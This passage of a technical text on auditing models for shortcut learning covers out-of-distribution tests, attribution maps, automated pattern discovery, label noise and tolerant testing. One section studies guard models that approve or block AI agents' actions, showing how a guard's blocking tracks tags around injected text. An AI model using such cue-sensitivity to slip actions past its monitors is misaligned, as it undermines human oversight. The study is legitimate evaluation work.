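As with untreated collapsed lungs, a gap can have a cause other than reliance on the feature. Many of the conflict cases will be patients whose appearance misled the staff, and these may be hard for any model. The model may also be using a related field instead, such as the note that a patient stayed in bed.

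Many developers test a model on a dataset from another source and take a good score as a sign that it has no shortcuts, without naming any candidate feature. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this practice in question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. They took five popular models trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of such questions, trained several more on it themselves, and ranked them all in two ways.

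One ranking used accuracy on each of five other datasets. The other ranking used five known shortcuts, such as preferring an answer near the question's words in the passage. For each shortcut, the team split SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Accuracy on SQuAD's held-out questions had a τ of 0.70 with the average shortcut ranking, so the two agreed on about 85% of pairs. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions had a τ of 0.09, barely better than a random order, and accuracy on SearchQA had a τ of 0.25. The other three datasets had slightly higher values than SQuAD. Even so, a developer who picked the most accurate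 model on NewsQA, one of those three, would have chosen a model that depended on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the most robust one available.

Štefánik and colleagues attribute part of this to shortcuts that the datasets share. Of the models they trained on the other datasets, those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA depended on the SQuAD shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. A test set can't expose a shortcut that works on it as well as on the training set, as with chest drains and collapsed lungs. But shared shortcuts don't explain everything, because TriviaQA was also one of the best datasets for exposing shortcuts in models trained on SQuAD.

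The comparison somewhat favors SQuAD, because the team measured the shortcuts on the same held-out questions that produced SQuAD's accuracy ranking. It also covers only one task and shortcuts that someone had already described. Still, it shows that data from elsewhere may be a worse guide to shortcuts than an ordinary held-out test, and an auditor can't tell this from the score alone.

### Maps of influential regions

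For images, an auditor can use an attribution map, which marks each region by how much it contributed to the model's output. Common methods such as Grad-CAM compute the map from the network's internal signals, which a hospital that rents a diagnostic service cannot see. But occlusion requires only queries. The auditor covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the model's score changes.

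For years, people mostly inspected such maps one image at a time. That works for a metal token in the corner, but nobody can point to the parts of a brain scan that reveal the patient's sex, although networks can predict it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the inspection with a measurement called OSCAR, which needs two models besides the audited one. A reference model learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute and the label are roughly unrelated, and an attribute model learns to predict the attribute.

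The procedure then has four steps:

1. Compute attribution maps for all three models on the same test images.
2. Divide each image into regions, rank the regions by their average attribution, and take each region's median rank over all images.
3. Remove from the audited model's ranking, and from the attribute model's, whatever the reference model's ranking predicts.
4. Correlate what is left of the two rankings.

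A high correlation means that the audited model uses the same regions as the attribute model, beyond what the task would explain. Achara and colleagues tested this on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, using deliberately skewed training data. For example, only 50 of the 10,000 X-rays broke the link between the patient's sex and fluid around the lungs. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and below zero on the faces.

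They also tried a simpler check by testing whether a small classifier could recover the patient's sex from the audited network's last layers. For one X-ray network, the small classifier's AUC was 0.924 when the network was trained on the heavily skewed data and 0.909 when it was trained on balanced data, although the balanced network treated the sexes far more evenly. Like the scanner information in the early layers of the photoacoustic classifier, information about sex was present whether or not the network's answers depended on it.

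OSCAR can mislead because it compares locations. A region of an X-ray may contain signs of both illness and sex, so it can rank highly for two models for different reasons. The method also assumes that the images are aligned, so that a given region always shows the same part of the body. It does not discover unknown attributes. The auditor has to name an attribute, tag the images with it and train a model to predict it, and OSCAR then returns a location. An auditor with only query access could in principle use occlusion maps if the supplier returns scores and not just yes or no, but would still have to train the other two models.

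An average over a whole dataset can also combine several shortcuts into one. In a follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) kept a separate map for each image and had a program sort the maps into eight recurring patterns. They credit Lapuschkin and colleagues with clustering attribution maps in 2019, though people then had to inspect the clusters to find the shortcuts. Achara and Manickam's team tested five image collections, again after deliberately strengthening the correlations. In the face collection, the model got nine of the ten images most typical of one pattern wrong. That figure is not typical, because the team chose to display the patterns with the highest error rates. In a fairer test, they learned the patterns on half of the images and used them to pick the riskiest fifth of the other half. That fifth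 contained well over a fifth of the model's errors.

This helps an auditor decide which images to look at first. The team covered the marked regions to see whether they affected the model's answers. Covering the regions that the maps tied to the task usually reduced accuracy more than covering random ones. Covering the regions tied to the shortcut had weaker and inconsistent effects. If those regions had caused the errors, covering them should have narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, but in several cases the gap widened. Achara and colleagues call these tests "not conclusive", partly because an image with covered patches is unlike anything the model was trained on.

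### Proposing candidates and checking them

The methods so far require a person to think of the feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step for text. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns yes or no. A program then measures how strongly each pattern is associated with each label in one part of the data, and keeps the patterns whose association with a label also appears in the rest.

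The program then tests each pattern on conflict cases, which are examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one linked to it. For instance, it keeps a pattern linked to "contradiction" only if the audited model predicts "contradiction" more often on these cases than on examples without the pattern. The language model GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove each remaining pattern while keeping the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the audited model's probability for the linked label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

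Ten patterns from a dataset in the same format as SNLI reached the model tests. BERT, a widely used language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten, which would look alarming from the data alone, but neither model used it.

The test on film reviews is harder to interpret. The program found ten words in each of two collections that predicted praise or blame well. Five in one collection and eight in the other occurred often enough to test, and removing them made almost no difference. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result because the task is about sentiment words. But the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so GPT-4o probably replaced "amazing" with another word of praise. If so, the result shows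 that the model doesn't depend on one particular word. The model could still add up words of praise without accounting for the sentence's meaning, the failure Gardner and colleagues had in mind.

The pipeline needs the model's probabilities and labelled examples like those the model was trained on. In a check of 100 of its edits, 94 kept the right label. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the rewriter usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. A program can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, such as word counts, so it can't detect a sarcastic tone or a doctor's style of writing.

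### How far association can exceed sensitivity

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, studied guards, which are models that approve or block an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them. For the same cue, they measured whether it predicts the labels in a benchmark, whether a guard's decisions correlate with it, and whether changing only the cue changes those decisions.

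In one benchmark of 1,220 agent steps, a pair of INFORMATION tags encloses text injected from outside sources. The tags appear in all 352 unsafe steps and in 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that blocks every step with the tags would catch all the unsafe steps but also wrongly block 37% of the safe ones. This first level of analysis doesn't involve a guard.

At the second level, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked 74.45% of the safe steps with the tags and 0.37% of those without, a gap of 74 percentage points. Rewording the tags had a much smaller effect. For the third level, Demirkiran and Ernstberger selected 64 steps, changed the tags to read UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT, and sent each version to the guard three times because its output can vary. The new wording lowered blocking by 8.33 points, while a control edit that altered only the spacing lowered it by 1.56.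 For another guard, GPT-5.6 Luna, the gap at the second level was 10.48 points and the rewording's effect was zero.

The tag edit measures sensitivity to the tag's wording. The new tags carry the same message as the old ones, only more plainly, so a guard that reacts to any warning about outside text would react to both. The edit therefore doesn't show that 66 of Haiku's 74 points were an illusion. The 74-point gap also includes every other difference between steps that involve outside text and steps that don't, and some of those are good reasons for caution. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that no one did a blind check of whether the edits kept the meaning. Another of their edits replaced the names of the agent's tools with meaningless codes and raised Haiku's blocking by 11.46 points, which might just be reasonable suspicion of an unfamiliar tool.

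Ranking the guards by gap was also a good way for an auditor to choose where to test. Haiku had the largest gap of the seven guards the team screened, and it did turn out to be sensitive to the edit. However, the gap was a poor predictor of what the test would find.

### A language model that audits by queries

A language model can also do the whole search itself, using only queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on models with known flaws. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained four kinds of model on 25 facts about each patient at enrolment, once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency, which gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in all.

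Each flaw changed the model's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds it gives to the bad outcome. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Liu and Yang planted eight flaws of each of three kinds:

- **Subgroup:** the model underestimates the risk by 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions.
- **Direction:** an established risk factor, such as drowsiness, has the opposite of its usual effect.
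- **Step:** the risk jumps or drops by 1 at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a current frontier model. Its only tool let it write and run code that sent patient records to the audited model and returned the log-odds. Liu and Yang gave it the same instructions for clean and flawed copies. They asked it to look for problems of exactly these three kinds but never mentioned planted flaws. They fixed the judging rules before any run and had a program apply them. Afterwards, they checked the tool calls for attempts to access the model by other means and found none in the audits by queries.

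The auditor examined each of 24 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so there were effectively 24 independent cases, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The one flaw the auditor missed was a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder. This was the smallest effect that Liu and Yang reversed, at 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others.

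A script they had written for the purpose found all 24. The comparison favors the script because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas the language model had to supply that knowledge itself. Still, an auditor who already knows what kind of flaw to look for can write such a script and doesn't need a language model.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Its runs listed 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. Of these, 655 (60%) failed the pre-specified check, which required an effect of at least 0.25 in the model's average behaviour. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. After seeing this result, they sorted the failures into three classes.

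| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Failed: real but small | Failed: true for some patients | Failed: not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

"Real but small" means the model's average behaviour showed an effect in the reported direction that was at least half the reported size but below 0.25. "True for some patients" means the model did what the report described for at least 5% of the training patients. On this reading, only the reports in the last column could be invented, and they make up 15% of the checkable reports. Even those may be true for the patient profile that the auditor constructed.

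The more favorable reading deserves some caution because Liu and Yang chose its thresholds after seeing the results. An accurate report can also be useless. On the two of the four kinds of model that work by adding up steps, the auditor listed 19.0 and 22.5 problems per run, compared with 1.5 on the logistic regressions. Most of those steps are how such models work, and few doctors would want to read about each one. Although the overall figure was 15%, the table also shows that the program could find no basis for more than half of the checkable claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction.

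The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But someone auditing a real model doesn't know whether it has a flaw, so they can't assume the first item is real. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. The first item passed the check in 6 runs and could not be found at all in 11.

None of this measures how well a language model finds shortcuts. In a triage model that relies too much on the portable field, that field has a strong effect in the direction that the hospital's records support. There is no step, neglected subgroup or reversed effect, and nothing in the model's outputs marks the reliance as improper. Liu and Yang say that their study doesn't show what the auditor would find if it weren't told the kind of flaw. The auditor also saw log-odds, in which a step of 0.25 is plain, whereas a supplier who returns only "urgent" or "not urgent"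 would hide most such steps.

The auditor was less reliable about medicine than about the models. It flagged 601 relationships in the clean models as unexpected from medical knowledge. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An auditor therefore needs data from new patients to tell whether an unexpected effect is real or an accident of the training data.

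### Taking candidates to a paired test

A candidate from any of these searches still needs to be tested with the paired edits described earlier, on records that weren't used to find it. A feature that stands out in one batch of data does so partly by chance, so it will usually look weaker in the next.

Testing several candidates takes a modest number of queries when they are tick-boxes. Suppose the searches produce 12 candidate fields for the triage model. The auditor can use the same records to test all of them, so each record takes 13 queries, one for the original and one for each edit. To keep the chance of missing an influence of 1% or more in any of the 12 fields below 5%, the auditor needs 546 records instead of the 299 for a single field, or 7,098 queries. Unhelpful candidates are therefore easy to rule out, and including too many does less harm than leaving out the feature the model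 relies on.

Images are harder to test because some candidate features can't be edited directly. The auditor of a skin-lesion model can't change the year in which a clinic took a photograph. The auditor first has to find a visible feature associated with the year, perhaps a dark border or a colour cast from an older camera, and then change it without altering the lesion. Until then, the model's reliance on the year is only suspected, even if the year ranks first among the candidates.

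## When answers, labels or feature tags are wrong

Papers on testing often assume "noise-free labels". For an auditor, the phrase covers three assumptions: that the recorded answer is the one the model really gives to that input, that the doctor's label is the right diagnosis, and that tags such as "portable scan" or "chest drain" are accurate. Each can fail without the others. Errors in the recorded answers can lead an auditor to clear a model that copies the scanner field, while errors in the doctors' labels can make a model that ignores the field appear to rely on it.

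### Noise that turns off the alarm

Suppose the triage model copies the portable field exactly, but the service returns the wrong answer to a random 1% of queries. The verification described earlier compares the answers with the named rule on 299 records and allows no mismatch. All 299 answers are correct with probability 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or about 5%. The other 95% of audits return "reject", wrongly concluding that no single field decides the output. The tester with three checks makes more queries, so it accepts this model only about 3% of the time.

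Naming the field is less fragile, but one wrong answer among the 11 designed queries can still lead the auditor to name the wrong field. At 1% noise, at least one answer is wrong in about 10% of audits. If the auditor sends each query three times and takes the majority answer, this falls to 0.3%.

In paired edits, noise has the opposite effect and creates apparent influence. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the probability that the service reverses an answer, independently each time. If the edit makes no difference to the model, the two answers differ only when the service reverses exactly one of them, which has probability 2η(1−η). If the edit does change the model's answer, the auditor sees a change unless the service reverses exactly one. With *I* for the true influence and *q* for the observed rate of changes,

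*q* = (1 − *I*) × 2η(1−η) + *I* × [1 − 2η(1−η)] = 2η(1−η) + *I*(1−2η)².

At η = 2%, the first term is 3.9%. Even for a model that never uses the portable field, the field's measured influence would therefore be almost four times the hospital's 1% threshold, and about 12 of 299 pairs would show a change.

The auditor can correct for this by sending unedited records twice and measuring how often the two answers differ. This repeat-query rate, *d*, estimates 2η(1−η), and (1−2η)² equals 1 − 2*d*, so

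*I* = (*q* − *d*)/(1 − 2*d*).

In the earlier audit, the low count for the second-desk control suggests there was little noise to remove. If another service's answers also changed 8.4% of the time under the portable edit but were inconsistent on 3.9% of 2,000 other records, the corrected influence would be 4.9%. The 95% interval would be about 3.3% to 6.4%, wider than for the raw count because both rates are estimates.

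Noise of this kind barely affects the net shift, because it adds changes in both directions. It multiplies the shift by 1 − 2η, so at η = 2% a shift of 7.7 percentage points becomes 7.4.

### Repeats with and without the edit

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers to a logic question with its answers to an equivalent version and to the identical question sent again. GPT-5 changed its answer on 14.3% of the equivalent versions and 6.3% of the identical ones. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 42.7% and 35.2%. Without the identical repeats, an auditor would attribute all of Qwen's changes to the presentation, when most of that 42.7% would have appeared without any edit.

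Subtracting the two rates gives about 8 points for both models, but noise also hides some real changes. Dividing the result by 1 − 2*d* corrects for this. If every question had two possible answers and the same noise rate, the corrected figures would be about 9% for GPT-5 and 25% for Qwen.

Equal noise is a strong assumption, because a model may be steady on clear cases and erratic on borderline ones. An auditor can do without it by repeating the edited records as well. For one patient, let *p* be the probability that the model answers "urgent" to the original, and *p*′ the probability that it does so for the edited copy. If the service draws each answer independently, the answers to the two versions differ with probability *p*(1−*p*′) + *p*′(1−*p*). Two answers to the original differ with probability 2*p*(1−*p*), and two answers to the copy with probability 2*p*′(1−*p*′). Subtracting the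 average of the last two from the first leaves

(*p* − *p*′)².

Subtracting the average rate of changes within versions from the rate of changes between versions therefore gives the average squared change in the probability of "urgent". This difference is zero only if the edit changes no patient's probability, even when the noise varies between patients. The logic study repeated only its original prompts and acknowledges that repeating both versions would give a stronger check.

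This measure can understate a large effect. An edit that raises every patient's probability of "urgent" from 40% to 60% scores only 4%, although it shifts a fifth of all answers to "urgent". The auditor should therefore report the net shift as well.

### How often services contradict themselves

Several recent medical studies have asked language models the same question more than once. One of them, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compares 150 pairs of responses per model to questions about respiratory illness. The triage advice had major inconsistencies in 1.3% of pairs from ChatGPT-5.5, 3.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.3% from Grok 4.1. With two possible answers and equal noise, those rates would correspond to η between about 0.7% and 2.7%. Even at the lowest rate, a true single-feature model would fail the 299-record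 verification about six times in seven.

Other tests found more disagreement. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models each assessed 50 short case descriptions three times. AQ was the most consistent, giving the same triage category all three times in 96% of cases, and Claude was the least consistent, at 78%. If two of the three runs agreed in every other case, a random pair of runs disagreed on 2.7% of cases for AQ and 14.7% for Claude. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports major triage inconsistencies in 3.3% to 13.3% of repeated pairs, but each model had just 30 pairs, so the highest figure represents four of them.

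Setting the temperature to zero, as many auditors would, may not remove the noise. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each next word, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. Some services, including DeepSeek's according to documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), accept the setting but ignore it. The paper also describes a check in which DeepSeek's R1 model received the same prompt twice at temperature zero and gave the same final answer with different derivations. Answers may vary even when a service applies the setting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero matched its own answers no more often than nine models without temperature control matched theirs.

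The auditor should compare the decisions in a model's answers rather than their wording. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 exercise plans for each of six patients at temperature zero. All 120 texts were different, but most of the plans for the patients with medical conditions still recommended low-intensity aerobic exercise.

### What voting removes

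Errors that a service draws anew each time it receives an input are called fresh noise, and majority voting reduces them. If each answer is wrong with probability 10%, the majority of five is wrong only when at least three are, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

At η = 2%, three repeats reduce the error to 0.12% and the false influence in paired edits from 3.9% to 0.24%. The 2,000 pairs then take 12,000 queries instead of 4,000.

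Majority voting works well only if the noise is spread evenly across records. Suppose instead that a model always gives the same answer on 80% of records and answers the other 20% by coin toss. On those 20%, a single answer differs from any fixed choice half the time, so the overall rate is still 10%. Taking the majority of five answers leaves that rate at 10%, because the majority of five coin tosses is equally likely to go either way.

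Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a pattern closer to the uneven case. He asked two small OpenAI models which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on the same question, but the median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and about a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%. If every question had been equally noisy, the majority of five votes would have matched the long-run majority about 98% of the time, but in his data it took 11 votes to reach 95%.

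Two of Yagubyan's design choices probably made the models look less consistent than a triage model would be. He deliberately chose closely matched responses, and he shuffled their order between trials. One of the models favoured whichever response came first, so some of its reversals may reflect the order rather than noise.

Persistent noise is the same every time the service receives the same input, so voting cannot remove it and the repeat control cannot detect it. A service that stores its earlier answers can make fresh noise look persistent. The second copy of a record then gets the stored answer, *d* comes out as zero, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the service has no noise.

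A control edit helps here because reversing the second-desk field creates a different record, which the service must answer separately. The control's rate of changed answers therefore includes both fresh and persistent noise. It also includes any real influence of the desk field, which is another reason to use several controls. Self-correction also works when the suspected rule depends on one field, because it infers the rule from many random records, so no single bad record can corrupt every inference.

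Whether a persistent odd answer counts as an error depends on what the hospital wants to know. If the live system gives the same odd answers for the same patients, they are part of the model's behaviour and the auditor should leave them in. If they come from the test connection, for instance because it cuts off long referral letters, the auditor should fix the connection first.

### A test that allows exceptions

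Even without noise, the strict verification can reject a model whose answers depend almost entirely on the scanner. A model that follows the portable field on 98% of coin-toss records is at distance 2% from a single-feature model, but it passes only 0.2% of the time.

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, introduced tolerant testing as a remedy. A tolerant test has two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. It must accept any model within ε₁ of a single-feature model and reject any model at least ε₂ away from every single-feature model. It may do either for models in between. The strict tester is the special case ε₁ = 0.

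Ron (2025) explains in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* that a strict tester has some unintended tolerance. If each of its *q* queries, taken individually, is a uniformly random input, the tester also accepts models within some constant times 1/*q* of the property. This tolerance is very small for the 299-record verification, where a model passes at least two thirds of the time only if it departs from the named rule on at most about 0.14% of records.

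Ron also shows that tolerant testing and measuring distance are essentially the same task. An auditor who can estimate a model's distance to within (ε₂ − ε₁)/2 can perform a tolerant test by accepting when the estimate is below the midpoint of the two thresholds. Conversely, an auditor with a tolerant test can estimate distance by running the test with thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, discarding a third of the possible range, and repeating until the range is narrow enough.

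For a single feature, such a test is cheap. Let the auditor set ε₁ = 2% and ε₂ = 5%, then proceed as follows:

1. Name a candidate field with the ten designed queries, using self-correction and the majority of five readings per binary digit. This takes 100 queries. For a model within 2% of a single-feature rule, it gives the wrong field at most 0.6% of the time.
2. Compare the model's answers with the candidate on 500 coin-toss records. If more than half disagree, switch to the opposite rule.
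3. Accept if at most 15 answers disagree.

At distance 2%, the auditor expects 10 mismatches, and the chance of seeing more than 15 is below 5%. At distance 5%, the auditor expects 25, and the chance of seeing 15 or fewer is below 3%. The whole test takes 600 queries, compared with 310 for the strict version. A wrong candidate can't produce a false alarm, because a model at least 5% away from every single-feature rule is also at least 5% away from the candidate.

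Two different fields cannot both pass. On coin-toss records, rules based on two different fields disagree half the time, so any model must disagree with at least one of them on at least 25% of records. A model that follows the majority of three fields disagrees with each of them on exactly 25%.

Fresh noise adds to the measured distance. If the true distance is *D* and the service reverses a share η of its answers, the auditor will observe

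*D*(1 − η) + (1 − *D*)η.

With η = 1%, distances of 2% and 5% appear as 3.0% and 5.9%, so an auditor using the cut-off of 15 would wrongly clear about four in ten models at distance 2%. The auditor can estimate η from repeated queries and raise the cut-off, but must also test more records to keep the same error rates.

Tolerance also makes deliberate interference harder. To hide a single-feature model, a supplier needs to reverse only one of the 299 answers in the strict test, but at least 16 of the 500 in the tolerant test.

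Other properties can be much harder to test tolerantly. In *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, Fischer and Fortnow constructed an object that consists mostly of identical copies of a message in a form that is hard to check. A tiny remaining part encodes the same message as a single-feature function, which is easy to check. A strict tester can rely on that part. A tolerant tester can't, because the part is so small that the tester must also accept objects in which only that part is corrupted. It has to check the message from the copies alone, and no fixed number of queries is enough for that.

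### The cost of tolerating more features

For a named set of fields, the distance has a simple form. Nadimpalli and Patel (2024), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*, write the model's answers as +1 and −1 and state it as

distance = ½ − ½ × the average, over all settings of the named fields, of |the model's average answer at that setting|.

Suppose the model classifies as urgent 97% of the coin-toss records with a portable scan and 1% of those without one. The average answers are 0.94 and −0.98, the average of their absolute values is 0.96, and the distance is 2%. The closest rule gives the more common answer at each setting, and the distance is the share of records that get the less common one.

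With *k* fields, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> settings, and the auditor usually doesn't know which *k* fields to use. Without tolerance, Blais's tester needs a number of queries roughly proportional to *k*. With tolerance, the known methods need far more:

| Tolerant method | Growth with *k*, at a fixed gap between ε₁ and ε₂ | Can later queries depend on earlier answers? |
|---|---|---|
| De, Mossel and Neeman, 2019 | 2<sup>*k*</sup>, times a power of *k* | no |
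| Nadimpalli and Patel, 2024 | 2 to the power √*k* | no |
| Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2025 | 2 to the power *k*<sup>1/3</sup> | yes |

The last two rows leave out logarithmic factors in the exponent, so they can't give actual query counts. Taken literally, the last row would give 16 queries for a tolerant test of 64 fields, which is fewer than even the strict test needs.

Nadimpalli and Patel also proved that no method that fixes all its queries in advance can do substantially better than theirs. Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025) got below that limit in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* by choosing later queries based on earlier answers, which proves that adapting helps.

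Nobody knows whether tolerant testing needs this many queries. Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, note that even for thresholds as far apart as 1% and 49%, there is no proof that an adaptive tester needs more than some fixed power of *k* queries. Such proofs do exist for thresholds that are very close together. Tal and Yuan also show that a quantum computer could use far fewer queries for some thresholds near 50%. That doesn't help the hospital, because a quantum tester has to run the model on many inputs in superposition, and a rented service accepts only ordinary inputs.

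A shortcut in an image may not correspond to any small set of inputs. De, Mossel and Neeman (2020), in *Robust testing of low-dimensional functions*, consider models that depend on a few weighted combinations of all the inputs, such as a faint pattern spread over every pixel. They argue that a real machine-learning model should be expected only to correlate with such a simple function, not to match it exactly. The number of queries their tolerant test needs does not depend on the number of pixels, but it grows quickly if the boundary between the model's two answers is intricate. The test also assumes that pixel values are drawn from bell curves, which produce images that look like static, not X-rays.

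### Labels that share the shortcut

Errors in the diagnosis labels can't affect influence, agreement or distance, because these measures don't use the labels. Label errors can affect accuracy on conflict cases, where their pattern matters more than their number.

Take the 1,000 invented patients again, for whom the portable field and the true urgency disagree in 50 cases. Suppose the hospital's labels come from staff who could see how the X-ray was taken and sometimes let it decide. If they do so in a share λ of the 50 conflict cases and are right about everyone else, then

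recorded accuracy of the copying model = 95% + 5% × λ

recorded accuracy of the flawless model = 100% − 5% × λ.

| Conflict cases labelled by the scanner | Conflict cases visible in the records | Copying model's recorded accuracy | Flawless model's recorded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 95% | 100% |
| 60% | 20 | 98% | 97% |
| all | 0 | 100% | 95% |

Once the scanner decides more than half of the labels in conflict cases, the copying model appears to be the better of the two. The mislabelled patients also drop out of the conflict group, because their recorded label now matches the portable field. When λ is 100%, no conflict cases are left, and portable scans would look like a perfect sign of urgency in the records. Scrambling the portable field would still lower the copying model's accuracy, but by 50 points instead of 45, which would make the field look even more valuable.

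Random label errors produce a false alarm instead. If a clerk mistypes 2% of the labels regardless of the scanner, 19 of the 950 patients for whom the field is right now look like conflict cases, and one of the 50 real conflict cases no longer does. The visible conflict group has 68 patients, more than a quarter of whom don't belong there. The flawless model is marked wrong on all 19, so its recorded accuracy is 72% on conflict cases and 99.9% on the rest. That gap is almost as wide as the majority model's real gap.

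The remedy for both is a second opinion from doctors who see neither the original label nor how the X-ray was taken. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* describes a check of this kind. Two emergency physicians independently reassessed 50 cases without seeing the nurses' triage levels or the models' predictions, and a third settled disagreements. The cases were a random sample with the same mix of triage levels as the dataset. A random sample would be inefficient for a shortcut audit because only two or three of 50 patients would be conflict cases.

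If the errors are random, the doctors can reassess all 68 visible conflict cases. Wrong labels that follow the scanner are harder to find because they belong to patients who seem unremarkable. With λ at 60%, 980 such patients include 30 hidden conflict cases. The auditor can narrow the search to patients whose oxygen level and lung shadow both contradict the portable field. In the example, this selects about 57 patients, of whom about 19 are hidden conflict cases.

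### Can a test identify the kind of noise?

*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of label noise, which differ in how much the errors may depend on the input. In random classification noise, every label flips with the same probability, as with the clerk's typing errors. In Massart noise, the probability may vary from patient to patient but must stay below a limit, usually less than one half. Adversarial noise has no such limit, and an opponent may choose which labels to corrupt.

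Labels that follow the scanner satisfy the Massart condition as long as λ is below one half. The right label is then still the more common one among conflict cases, so the correct triage rule is the most accurate on the recorded labels. When λ is above one half, the condition fails and the shortcut is more accurate on those labels than the correct rule, as in the table.

Goel and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can check such a condition from the data. Their procedure fits a classifier and then runs a test. If the test accepts, the procedure guarantees that no other rule of the same type has noticeably lower error on the data. The test must also accept, with high probability, whenever the data satisfy the assumptions.

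The rules they studied are halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off, here set so that half of all inputs fall on each side. If the inputs follow a bell curve and the Massart noise is capped at some value below one half, the procedure runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs and the required accuracy. The problem becomes much harder if the noise may reach one half. When every label is a coin toss, learning is trivial because no rule beats guessing, but proving that no rule beats guessing takes more than polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions.

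*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extended this to halfspaces with any cut-off, such as a triage rule that marks only a tenth of patients as urgent. Part of the test checks for regions of the data where the labels contradict the fitted classifier more often than the noise limit allows. The running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential, and earlier work suggests this is hard to avoid.

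Such a guarantee is not evidence that the labels are true. If the staff let the scanner decide every conflict case, the recorded labels follow the rule "portable means urgent" without exception. That rule is a halfspace, and the labels have no noise relative to it. If the inputs met the other assumptions, the test would have to accept and would certify the shortcut as the best rule, and only new evidence about the patients could expose the problem.

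### Wrong feature tags

When a record has a tick-box for portable scanners, the auditor can flip it without knowing whether the original value was correct. The result measures the model's reliance on the box, which isn't quite the same as reliance on the scanner if clerks sometimes tick the box wrongly. For images, the auditor needs tags to sort the cases into groups, and wrong tags put some cases in the wrong group.

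Suppose a model detects 90% of collapsed lungs when the patient has a chest drain and 70% when there is none, and the two groups are the same size. Someone then tags the images for drains and gets a random 10% wrong. The images tagged "drain" are 90% images with a drain and 10% images without one, so the measured detection rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. In the other group it is 72%, so the measured gap is 16 points instead of the true 20.

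In general, with balanced groups and random tag errors at rate ρ (the Greek letter rho),

measured gap = (1 − 2ρ) × true gap.

The auditor can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2ρ, which also widens the margin of error. At ρ = 50%, the tags carry no information and the measured gap disappears.

Unequal groups make the same error rate far more damaging. If only 5% of the patients have a drain and the tagger still gets 10% of all images wrong, most of the images tagged "drain" don't show one. The factor is then

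(share of "drain" tags that are right) + (share of "no drain" tags that are right) − 1 = 32.1% + 99.4% − 1 = 31.6%,

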